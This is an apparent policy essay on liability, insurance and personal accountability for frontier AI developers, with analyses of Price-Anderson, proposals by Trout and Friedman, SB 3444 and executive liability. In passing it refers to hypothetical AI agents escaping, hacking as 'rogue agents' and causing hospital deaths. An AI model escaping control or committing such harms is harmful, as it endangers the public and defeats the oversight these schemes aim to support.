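Supporters of Price-Anderson reply that the second layer gives every owner a reason to worry about the safety of other owners' reactors. In December 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout reports that when one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of the utility's two top executives. The industry's jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO.

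Shared liability may not explain much of this. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident. The industry was more worried about public support for nuclear power, which had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46%, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

Even at today's figures, the second layer gives owners only a weak reason to monitor each other. Suppose better management at one plant would cut its yearly chance of a $16 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The owners of the other 94 reactors would together save an expected $7.4 million or so a year, or $79,000 per reactor. If such an accident would also lead the government to close every reactor, and each was worth $2 billion, the same improvement would save a further expected $1 million a year per reactor. The risk of closure would then give owners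 much more reason to monitor each other than the second layer does. AI developers may already have a similar reason, because a disaster at one could lead governments to shut them all down.

### A capped scheme for AI

In his 2024 paper on lessons from nuclear power, Trout proposes making frontier developers' liability for Critical AI Occurrences strict, exclusive and limited, and requiring insurance for it. His version of strict liability would still let a developer argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit the damage. Exclusive liability would channel every claim to the developer, so a hospital that had carelessly replaced its nurses with AI would face no claims that might push it to bring them back.

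Trout has several arguments for a cap:

- A developer's liability already has a limit, because it cannot pay more than it owns. If the law sets the cap well above that and requires insurance up to the cap, victims get more than they would without either rule.
- Without a cap, premiums would be too high for developers to afford, and the public would lose the benefits of their models.
- Developers probably can't do much more to prevent rare, extreme accidents however large the threat. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would mostly lead them to offer less AI, not safer AI.

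The first argument is sound, as long as the developer can buy the insurance. In the running example, a developer can spend $500 million a year on precautions that cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If it has to insure up to a cap, and the insurer can see its precautions, taking them saves it 1% of the cap each year in premiums. With a cap of $16 billion, as in the nuclear industry, it would save only $160 million, so it wouldn't take them. The cap has to be at least $50 billion for the savings to cover the $500 million.

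The last argument is less convincing. Posner and Shavell would say that offering less AI is the right response if a model's expected harm exceeds its benefits. Trout also doesn't show that care stops improving once liability reaches $200 billion. Suppose another precaution costs $3 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point. It would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, but with a $200 billion cap it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $2 billion.

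Insurance has a further advantage if the leading developers are the ones that most underestimate the danger. A developer that thinks an accident is almost impossible will ignore the damages it might owe, but it still has to pay this year's premium. Trout thinks the leaders are likely to be the ones that underestimate the danger most, because a company that believes its models are safe will invest more and move faster. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one that has most overestimated the prize's value.

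Trout expects insurers to supervise AI developers better than they supervise most customers. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, as they do for nuclear plants through American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). The pool would have no competitors, so it could fund safety research without helping a rival, and developers could not leave for a more lenient insurer. It could also overcharge, so Trout suggests regulating its premiums or encouraging developers to insure each other.

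### The state as insurer of last resort

Some losses are too large for any group of insurers to cover. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. For such losses, Trout proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government insure developers and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk.

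Developers would pay the fee in advance, so it could influence them even if the disaster left no courts or surviving victims. In the running example, if the government could see the developer's precautions and covered all losses above the developer's own $10 billion, the fee would make those precautions worthwhile, just as a $90 billion insurance policy would.

The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own staff, about the risks. Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

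Suppose the survey asks whether a model has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Respondents predict on average that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. The score for "yes" is the natural logarithm of 40/25, which is 0.47, and the score for "no" is the natural logarithm of 60/75, which is −0.22. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions. The method works because people usually think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Someone who believes the answer is "yes" will therefore expect that answer to be more common than predicted.

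The method produces honest answers only if respondents have no larger reason to lie. A bonus of $10,000 will not persuade a developer's employee to give an answer that adds $10 million to the company's fee. Employees of several developers could also agree to say "no". In a survey of hundreds of outside experts, a few dishonest answers would change the result very little, but those experts know less about unreleased models.

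Even an honest survey may produce a fee that a developer can't pay. For a one in a million yearly chance of killing everyone, the fee would be $80 billion, about five times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. For a one in a billion chance, it would be $80 million. Experts disagree by much more than a factor of a thousand. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5%. Although that estimate was for AI in general, a fee based on it would be more than thirty times the world's yearly output. Such a fee would effectively ban frontier AI. That may be the right policy if the survey is right, but a legislature should decide on it openly.

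Trout would spend the fees on safety research that developers choose through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. The square root of a project's total funding equals the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If six developers each gave a project $1 million, it would receive $36 million in total, but if one gave $6 million and the others gave nothing, it would receive only $6 million. This favours research that helps the whole industry, which no single developer has enough reason to fund.

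A government might also charge fees that don't reflect risk, as Michigan and Illinois did for fuel tanks. Risk-based fees would need protection from lobbying by developers that together are worth trillions of dollars.

### Making rivals pay

Legislators could also avoid using public money by making other developers pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, its rivals cover the rest. He models the scheme on the associations through which American insurers pay policyholders' claims when another insurer fails.

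Suppose six developers have $10 billion of assets each, and one is considering the $500 million of precautions. The precautions would halve the risk of an accident, saving that developer only $100 million a year in expected damages. Under shared residual liability, an accident would also cost its five rivals their combined $50 billion, so the precautions would save them $500 million a year. Together, the six would save $600 million by spending $500 million, so the rivals gain by making the careless developer take the precautions. Each rival could pay $80 million towards the cost and still be $20 million better off, while the careless developer would break even.

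Friedman would set each rival's share using a formula that estimates its riskiness from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American bank regulators calculate deposit insurance fees in a similar way. But none of these three figures measures precautions. A developer could spend $500 million on safety without reducing its share, and a careful company with large models could owe more than a reckless one with smaller models.

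Sharing losses can make companies careless because others pay for their mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has nothing left. In the example, that developer would still lose its whole $10 billion first, so the scheme would not make it less careful.

He also considers exceptions. For example, a failing developer might be close to a discovery that would make everyone's models safer, and its staff and models might go to a less careful company if it collapsed. An official could then ask its rivals to pay earlier, perhaps as a loan. Such exceptions would weaken the scheme, because every failing developer would claim to be close to a breakthrough.

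It also seems unfair that the most careful developer could go bankrupt because of a rival's recklessness. A limit on each company's contribution, like the one in Price-Anderson, would reduce that risk. But if no rival had to pay more than $1 billion, the precautions would save the six developers only $150 million a year in total, so the rivals would no longer have enough reason to insist on them.

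### Free-riding, collusion and losses that hit all at once

Free-riding could prevent the rivals from acting. If one of the five refused to contribute to the precautions, the other four would have to pay $100 million each, exactly what each would save. If two refused, the deal would cost the remaining three more than it saved them. Free-riding would also be a problem if all six developers needed the same precautions. Agreeing to take them would cost each developer $500 million and save it $600 million, but a developer that secretly broke the agreement would save $500 million and lose only $100 million. For the agreement to hold, the developers would have to be able to inspect one another.

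Developers that inspect each other and agree on working practices could also agree on prices or release dates. A joint six-month delay to new models might be a good precaution, but it might also be a way to sell the old models for longer. The group could also require new companies to meet standards that only existing members could afford.

Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful under American competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would cover agreements about tests, security and incidents, but not prices or customers, and would allow a regulator to attend the meetings. Agreements on delays would need case-by-case approval, because they combine a real safety benefit with the usual harm of a cartel.

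A single accident could also make every developer poorer at once. In the example, the precautions are worthwhile only if the rivals have at least $40 billion between them. If customers and investors fled the whole industry and the rivals' assets fell by more than 20%, the precautions would no longer be worthwhile. If their assets halved, the precautions would save the six developers $350 million a year instead of $600 million.

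According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company but could not price thousands of simultaneous claims. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could build up across different kinds of insurance. A pool of AI developers would be especially vulnerable to simultaneous claims, because its members use similar methods and may share the same undiscovered fault.

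### A mutual insurer

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers, which would be owned by the developers it insures and funded by their premiums. The insurer would enforce safety standards, arrange for members to review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. All three authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that Kvist co-founded, so they have a commercial interest in making insurance part of AI policy.

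They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would have a better reason to investigate, because its members would pay for the next accident. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an earlier article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. Shipowners have also insured each other through mutual clubs since the nineteenth century, and these clubs now cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

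A mutual could solve part of the free-riding problem by making precautions a condition of cover and charging careless members more. This would matter most if the law required insurance and no other company sold it, because a developer that lost its cover would then have to stop work. Collusion would also be more dangerous, since established developers could keep out a competitor by refusing to cover it.

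Members would also have to tell rivals about their mistakes. When INPO began, American power companies mostly had local monopolies, so one could show another how it had fixed a valve without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of why an agent escaped may reveal how the company trained it. The mutual could employ independent investigators and circulate only their conclusions, but members would then learn less from each other.

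Building up enough money would take years. If the six developers each paid in $1 billion a year, the fund would have $60 billion after ten years, before investment returns. But if each had a 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident, there would be about a 70% chance of at least one during those ten years. Even if they all took the precautions, the chance would be about 45%. The mutual would therefore need the right to demand more from its members after an accident, as under Price-Anderson, or a government guarantee in its early years.

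### Stetler's three tiers

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to buy private liability insurance, with an industry-run pool to absorb recurring losses that are not catastrophic and the federal government to reinsure rare, extreme ones. He cites the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent, but the Act uses the industry's money for large accidents rather than recurring losses.

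| Scheme | Who pays first | Who pays for larger losses |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | The site's private insurers | All reactor owners up to the cap, then Congress if it chooses |
| Trout's capped liability | The developer's insurers, up to the cap | Nobody under this scheme |
| Trout's state insurer | The developer | The government, in return for a fee based on risk |
| Shared residual liability | The developer, until it has nothing left | Its rivals |
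| Stetler's three tiers | Private insurers and an industry pool | The federal government |

The nuclear arrangement seems better for AI. A large developer can pay for a $300 million accident itself, so it already has a reason to prevent one. If six developers shared that loss equally through a pool, the developer whose carelessness caused it would pay only $50 million. The pool is more necessary for a $30 billion accident, which no developer could pay for alone. Because they would share the cost, the other developers would also have a strong reason to prevent such an accident.

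The government would also need to charge for the federal tier. Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, which Stetler also treats as a precedent, the government shares insurers' losses from a large attack without charging in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through surcharges on policies. Free cover makes some sense for terrorism because the owner of an office building can do little to stop an attack. But an AI developer can do a great deal to make its model less dangerous, and free cover would remove one reason to do so.

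### The case for exemptions

Legislators can also exempt developers from some liability, as they have sometimes done with good reason for other industries. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove most manufacturers out of the American market, and in 1986 Congress limited those lawsuits. A vaccine protects many people who never pay for it, so a manufacturer that has to pay for every injury may stop making a vaccine that does much more good than harm. An AI developer that gives its model away could be in the same position. But Congress also set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without proof of fault.

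Exemptions can also encourage precautions. A law that held developers strictly liable unless they took the $500 million of precautions would give them the same incentive as a negligence rule. The precautions would then be worthwhile for a developer with $25 billion of assets, not only for one with $50 billion. Developers would also know in advance what they had to do.

But legislators would have to write the right precautions into the law and keep them up to date. The victims of a careful developer would get nothing without a separate fund. As under a negligence rule, a developer would have no reason to do more than the law required.

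### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois bill SB 3444 required much less than this in return for exempting developers from liability for the largest harms. A developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly only had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The bill required only a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing, risk thresholds and safeguards. It set no minimum standard for these, and the developer could redact details to protect its trade secrets.

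A developer that had produced such a protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety code for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency test its models, whether or not they passed. The developer did not need a new protocol or report for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated. The exemption did not come with a compensation fund.

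The bill might well have covered the 120 deaths in the earlier hospital example, because the system acted without human intervention and a person who gave the same doses could have committed a crime of negligence. If so, the developer would have paid nothing. The families could have collected at most $230 million from the other two companies, compared with $600 million if all three had been jointly liable.

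OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Its spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also told CBS News that it wanted consistent state rules that could inform a national framework. That aim is reasonable, because fifty different sets of rules would cost developers a lot and might not make anyone safer. But states can adopt the same safety rules without exempting anyone from liability.

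Anthropic opposed the exemption, telling CBS News that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost complete protection in return for a very weak requirement.

By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a report that quotes OpenAI's testimony to the state Senate: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". OpenAI said it had backed the bill for its contribution to common safety standards and had been silent on the exemption. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which requires the safety protocol and the report only as conditions for the exemption, so that without the exemption the bill would have required almost nothing of developers.

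SB 3444 missed its deadline for a Senate vote on 22 May. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported another bill, SB 315, which requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, follow them and hire outside auditors. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported that the Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5. Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026) reported in July that the governor had signed it.

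### The federal government's position

The Trump administration also opposes exemptions. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee not to give AI labs "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to hold the creators liable for what they build, and that the labs were asking for an exemption while calling for a slowdown.

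It is not clear that they were. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. That sounds like the exemption from competition law that Friedman suggests. Congress could grant it, so that developers could agree on precautions, and still require them to pay victims. Bessent's criticism fits SB 3444 better, though OpenAI had disowned the bill's exemption four months before.

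Refusing an exemption, as Bessent does, also leaves existing law unchanged, so it wouldn't make a careful developer pay for its agent's break-in if the law doesn't already. Bessent's position conflicts with the White House's March recommendation against penalising developers for other people's crimes. A developer whose model helped a terrorist make a pathogen could cite that recommendation in asking for the protection Bessent rejects.

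Bessent seems to oppose a state backstop too. He said in a later television interview that the government could not absolve the laboratories and take responsibility itself (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Some industry officials have asked for a backstop, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Bessent is right to refuse one that costs developers nothing. But hospitals, banks and the army may soon depend on a few AI companies, and a future government might rescue one after a disaster, as Japan rescued TEPCO, whatever Bessent says now. If lenders expect a rescue, developers already have some of the benefit of a backstop without paying for it. A compulsory risk-based fee, like the one Trout proposes, would at least make them pay.

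## Personal liability of managers and shareholders

Insurance, industry pools and state fees all take money from organisations, but individuals decide whether to train a model or delay its release. Damages that ruin the company may cost those individuals very little, so some legislators and scholars would make managers or shareholders pay as well.

### What a chief executive stands to lose

Suppose a chief executive can release a model in March or spend six months on precautions first. Releasing it in March earns her a $20 million bonus but adds one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion accident over the next ten years. The added risk increases expected harm to society by $1 billion, but it increases the damages the developer can expect to pay by only $100 million, because the developer has only $10 billion of assets. The chief executive owns $50 million of shares, which an accident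 would make worthless, and she plans to sell them and leave in three years. If the accident is equally likely in any year, the added risk costs her an expected $150,000.

Her financial incentives all favor choosing March. A larger damages award wouldn't change that, because $10 billion in damages would already bankrupt the company and her shares can't fall below zero.

In theory, a company that has to pay for accidents will discipline careless managers by cutting their bonuses or dismissing them. But shareholders of a company that can't pay for the harm have less reason to insist on care, and a manager who has already left can't be dismissed. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, calculated that the top five executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and its collapse in 2008, and their counterparts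 at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both groups also lost a great deal on shares they had kept, so they probably hadn't expected the collapse.

Managers found liable seldom pay the damages themselves. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets a company reimburse a manager who acted in good faith for damages owed to outsiders. Directors' insurance covers much of the rest. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which non-executive directors of American public companies had paid with their own money.

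### The forms of personal liability

| Form | Must the manager be at fault? | Who receives the money | Can the company or an insurer pay instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for the manager's own tort | Usually | Victims | Usually |
| Suit on the company's behalf for failed oversight | Yes, and in Delaware it must be bad faith | The company | An insurer often can |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | No proof of knowledge or intent, but the manager must have had the power to prevent the offence | The state, if there is a fine | Sometimes for a fine, never for prison |
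| British senior-manager regime | Yes, a failure to take reasonable steps | The state | No, for a fine |
| Reclaimed pay | Depends on the rule | The company | No, under US stock exchange rules |

A manager who personally commits a tort is liable for it even if she was acting for her company, but her job title alone does not make her liable. Florida's suit over ChatGPT tests this distinction. *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children* (Gold, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "personally liable for the harm he has caused Floridians". According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, the state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's documents had warned since at least 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes, and that Altman overruled safety staff. If he can prove both, he has a case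 about Altman's own conduct, but proving only that Altman ran the company would probably not be enough.

Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. In Delaware they must show bad faith, meaning that the directors made no attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Directors of an AI developer could probably avoid this kind of liability by having a safety committee that meets and keeps minutes.

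### United States v. Park

American law can punish a manager who neither knew of an offence nor took part in it. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. In 1970 federal inspectors told him about rats and mice in a Philadelphia warehouse, and they later found more in Baltimore. Park said he had assigned the cleanup to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him under the food safety laws, and the judge fined him $250.

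The Supreme Court upheld a conviction under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in United States v. Park (1975). Under this doctrine, prosecutors need to show only that a manager had the authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation and failed to do so. The liability is strict rather than absolute because the manager can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

Penalties can be much heavier than a $250 fine. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010 with about 1,900 reported cases, a judge sentenced two egg producers, a father and son, to three months in prison each. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, although one of the three judges thought the doctrine required at least negligence.

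The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies to offences such as selling contaminated food or polluting water, and Congress would need to create a similar offence for AI. Congress could, for example, make it an offence to test hacking agents without isolating them from the internet. A chief executive could then be guilty even if she did not know about the test.

### Senior managers and reclaimed pay

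Britain adopted a different rule for bankers in 2016, after the financial crisis. Each senior manager has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine the manager, but only if they prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had first required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but dropped that requirement before the regime began.

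The closest case to AI is a software failure at TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank managed its main contractor properly. His fine was small, but British rules forbid a bank from paying such fines for its staff. Parliament also made it a crime to cause a bank's failure through a reckless decision, punishable by up to seven years in prison, though nobody appears to have been imprisoned for it.

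Reclaiming pay is a milder penalty. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to take back executives' bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts, even if the executives were not at fault. That rule does not apply to accidents. British banks must be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, including for serious failures of risk management. A similar rule for AI could make the chief executive in the example repay her $20 million four years after leaving.

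### The TEPCO directors

The largest award against individual managers followed the Fukushima accident. TEPCO itself was liable without fault, but its shareholders had to prove that the directors had breached their duty of care to the company. In 2012 a group of shareholders sued five former executives for ¥22 trillion, to be paid to TEPCO. Fortune (2022) reported that the claim included ¥8 trillion to decommission the plant.

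In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, then worth $94 billion. The presiding judge said they "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility" (Yamaguchi, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, 2022). The court found that protective measures would have taken about two years, and that the executives had failed to act for longer than that (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). TEPCO had already made some rooms in the plant watertight. The court cleared a fifth executive, who had joined the board in 2010, presumably too late to finish the work.

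The four executives could never have paid the ¥13 trillion award. If each had owned ¥1 billion, together they would have covered 0.03% of it. An award of ¥4 billion would already have taken everything they had, so nearly all of the ¥13 trillion could neither deter them nor compensate anyone.

On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the case depended on a government earthquake assessment from 2002, and that the judges did not think the tsunami had been foreseeable. They also rejected the shareholders' request for the full ¥22 trillion, according to TerraDaily. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled. In March 2025 the Supreme Court had confirmed the acquittal of two of the executives in the only criminal trial over the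 accident. The case against a third, the former chairman, ended when he died, according to *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC.

Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, complained that nobody could now be liable for neglecting safety, because it is still impossible to predict earthquakes and tsunamis, MarketBeat reported. He exaggerates, since a director who ignored a well-understood danger such as a locked fire exit could still be liable. But he has a point about unprecedented disasters, which include any AI catastrophe. An AI developer's managers could more easily persuade a court that a catastrophe was unforeseeable, because they may have only a few worrying test results and experts who disagree about them, whereas TEPCO's managers had a calculation of how high the wave might be.

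The two Japanese courts reached opposite conclusions about the same managers, and the second court ruled 14 years after the accident. A manager deciding whether to delay a model's release can learn little from these rulings about what the law expects of her.

### Making shareholders pay

Shareholders receive a company's profits but normally lose no more than they paid for their shares. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) proposed removing that limit when the company owes damages to accident victims. A bank that lends to a company can charge more for the risk of not being repaid, or demand a guarantee. Someone the company poisons can't bargain beforehand, so Hansmann and Kraakman saw little reason for the victim to bear the loss.

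One proposal would make each shareholder liable for unpaid damages in proportion to his stake in the company. In the running example, an accident causes $100 billion of harm and the developer has $10 billion, which leaves $90 billion unpaid. An investor with 10% of the shares would owe $9 billion. Someone who had invested $1,500 in a company worth $1.5 trillion would own a billionth of it and owe $90.

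Under joint and several liability, a rich shareholder could have to cover what the others can't pay, so people might stop buying shares in dangerous businesses. Proportionate liability avoids this because each shareholder owes only part of the damages, but victims don't recover the parts owed by shareholders who can't pay.

The proposal would also give a developer with few assets much of the incentive it lacks to take precautions. In the example, precautions costing $500 million a year save the company only $100 million a year in expected damages, but under the proposal they would save its shareholders another $900 million. The shareholders would therefore want the company to take the precautions, though they would still have to persuade the chief executive.

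Hansmann and Kraakman also had to prevent shareholders from selling as soon as they heard bad news. They would hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers first realised that claims were very likely, whichever came first. That date would be obvious after a sudden AI disaster, but much harder to determine for a chatbot that contributed to 100 deaths over a year.

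The securities lawyer Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors whom American courts could not reach. This is a problem for AI, since funds owned by Gulf states have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Amazon and Google also own parts of Anthropic, and a court could easily collect from them. The ARCH Act exempts investors like these if they do not manage the developer's work.

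### Bank shareholders and double liability

Investors have accepted a limited version of this rule before. From the 1860s until the 1930s, shareholders in American national banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who owned a share with a face value of $100 could lose what he had paid for it and owe the bank's creditors up to $100 more. Many states had similar rules for the banks they chartered. *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders* (Macey and Miller, 1992) found that officials collected about half of the money they demanded from shareholders of failed national banks.

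*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) concluded that double liability made state banks less risky in calm times but not during severe financial distress. That would be a serious weakness of double liability, but *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, by Aldunate, Jenter, Korteweg and colleagues, found an effect during the Great Depression. It compared about 4,200 banks in neighbouring states and found that those with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29% more often than those with stricter liability rules.

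### New England's bankers

The best evidence on managers comes from a change in marriage law. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Their managers usually owned shares, so double liability put their personal wealth at risk. When a woman married under the old law, most of her movable property became her husband's, and his creditors could take it. New England's states then passed laws that protected the property of newly married women. As a result, only bankers who had married before the change could lose their wives' money if their bank failed.

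The states passed their laws in different years, so bankers of similar ages could have married before or after their state's law. That makes the comparison more convincing than one between bankers who chose how much to risk, though couples who married later may have differed in other ways.

Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their own capital. They were more likely to keep renewing bad loans and break lending rules, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that this extra risk-taking led to more investment in the surrounding county.

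The bankers owed money because their banks had failed, without any proof that they had been careless. The study is therefore better evidence for strict personal liability than the TEPCO case, where the dispute was entirely about fault. But a bank manager in 1870 knew his borrowers and had seen other banks fail. His wealth was also large compared with his bank's, whereas an AI executive's wealth is tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

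### What the ARCH Act means for a chief executive

The ARCH Act could make some managers strictly liable for an entire catastrophe, although it is hard to tell which ones. The Future of Life Institute's bill defines a frontier developer to include any person who controls the company by managing the day-to-day building, testing or release of its AI models. A chief executive who approves training runs and release dates seems to fit. She might argue that the board controls the company because it can dismiss her, but the bill exempts an "individual member of a governing body" who does not exercise this day-to-day authority. That exemption would be largely unnecessary if individuals could never count as developers.

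If the definition includes her, the families of the 120 hospital patients in the earlier example could demand the whole $600 million from her without proving that she had done anything wrong. This is harsher than *Park*, because under the bill she could not argue in her defence that she was powerless, and her liability would have no limit. The company might also seek contribution from her for what it had paid.

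The same definition also includes any person whom a developer controls through day-to-day managerial authority. Lawyers normally use such wording for subsidiaries, but an engineer works under her employer's managerial authority too. Read literally, the bill would make both that engineer and a safety researcher who had argued against the release liable for the whole $600 million. A court would probably avoid this by deciding that the definition covers only companies, but then the chief executive would not be liable either. The institute should list the individuals it means to hold liable.

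Board members who leave daily management to others are exempt, even if they vote to release the model. One reason for the exemption is that a part-time director can't follow every training run. But the board also decides how to pay the chief executive, and in the earlier example, the directors who offered her $20 million for a release in March would owe nothing. A chief executive could also try to avoid liability by handing daily decisions to a head of research who owned very little.

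Section 7(c) of the bill cancels contracts that make outsiders reimburse a developer, but it doesn't stop the developer from reimbursing its own chief executive. The company can therefore cover the executive's personal liability until it goes bankrupt.

However, an insurer is an outsider and a liability policy is a promise to reimburse, so section 7(c) as worded would cancel directors' insurance and the developer's own liability insurance for claims under the act. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the only practice criticized in the bill's findings is developers shifting liability to their customers. It would be a serious mistake, because victims of a bankrupt developer may depend on its insurance. Adding one sentence that exempts insurance policies would correct it.

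### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed in his own name that companies be strictly, jointly and severally liable for harm from AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had strong safety guarantees. An agency, or an auditor it had approved, would judge the evidence. Models trained with relatively little computing power would also qualify. Aguirre argues that lawsuits take years and that fines mean little to the largest companies, so their leaders should have something of their own at stake. He expects that most leaders would then wait to build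 systems that don't qualify until they could control them. He thinks legislators can introduce liability quickly, but that large risks ultimately need regulation.

Aguirre's proposal covers board members, whom the ARCH Act exempts, but it requires proof of serious fault, which the act does not. This is fairer to an individual who may lose her house, but it also makes liability much easier to escape. For example, a court might find that OpenAI's leaders were careless to miss the significance of their agents' messages, but not grossly negligent. The chief executive who skipped six months of precautions for a bonus would be easier to hold liable, if someone could prove she knew about the danger.

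### The Senate's criminal provisions

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley presented his plan to apply criminal hacking laws to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. According to Grande's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (2026), supporters argued that civil and criminal liability together would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, supported a role for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent could limit it, because legislators wrote that requirement for human offenders. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

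The bill that Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the next day deals with Ohm's problem by making it a crime to neglect reasonable safeguards, even if the developer did not intend any hacking. According to MeriTalk, Murphy said that the bill "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time".

A company can't go to prison, so Murphy's threat of prison depends on how the law connects a company's failure to a particular person. Prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that the chief executive of a company with several layers of managers knew the safeguards were inadequate. They would succeed much more often if her authority over the safeguards were enough to convict her, as in *Park*, but courts might then imprison someone who had relied on a competent security team. Congress could allow only fines for convictions based on authority alone, and require proof of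 knowledge or recklessness for prison.

### Managers who cannot pay

No manager is rich enough to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose the law could take everything the chief executive owned, including her bonus, if an accident happened within the ten years. She would have $70 million at risk, but releasing the model in March would still cost her an expected $700,000, far less than the $20 million she would gain.

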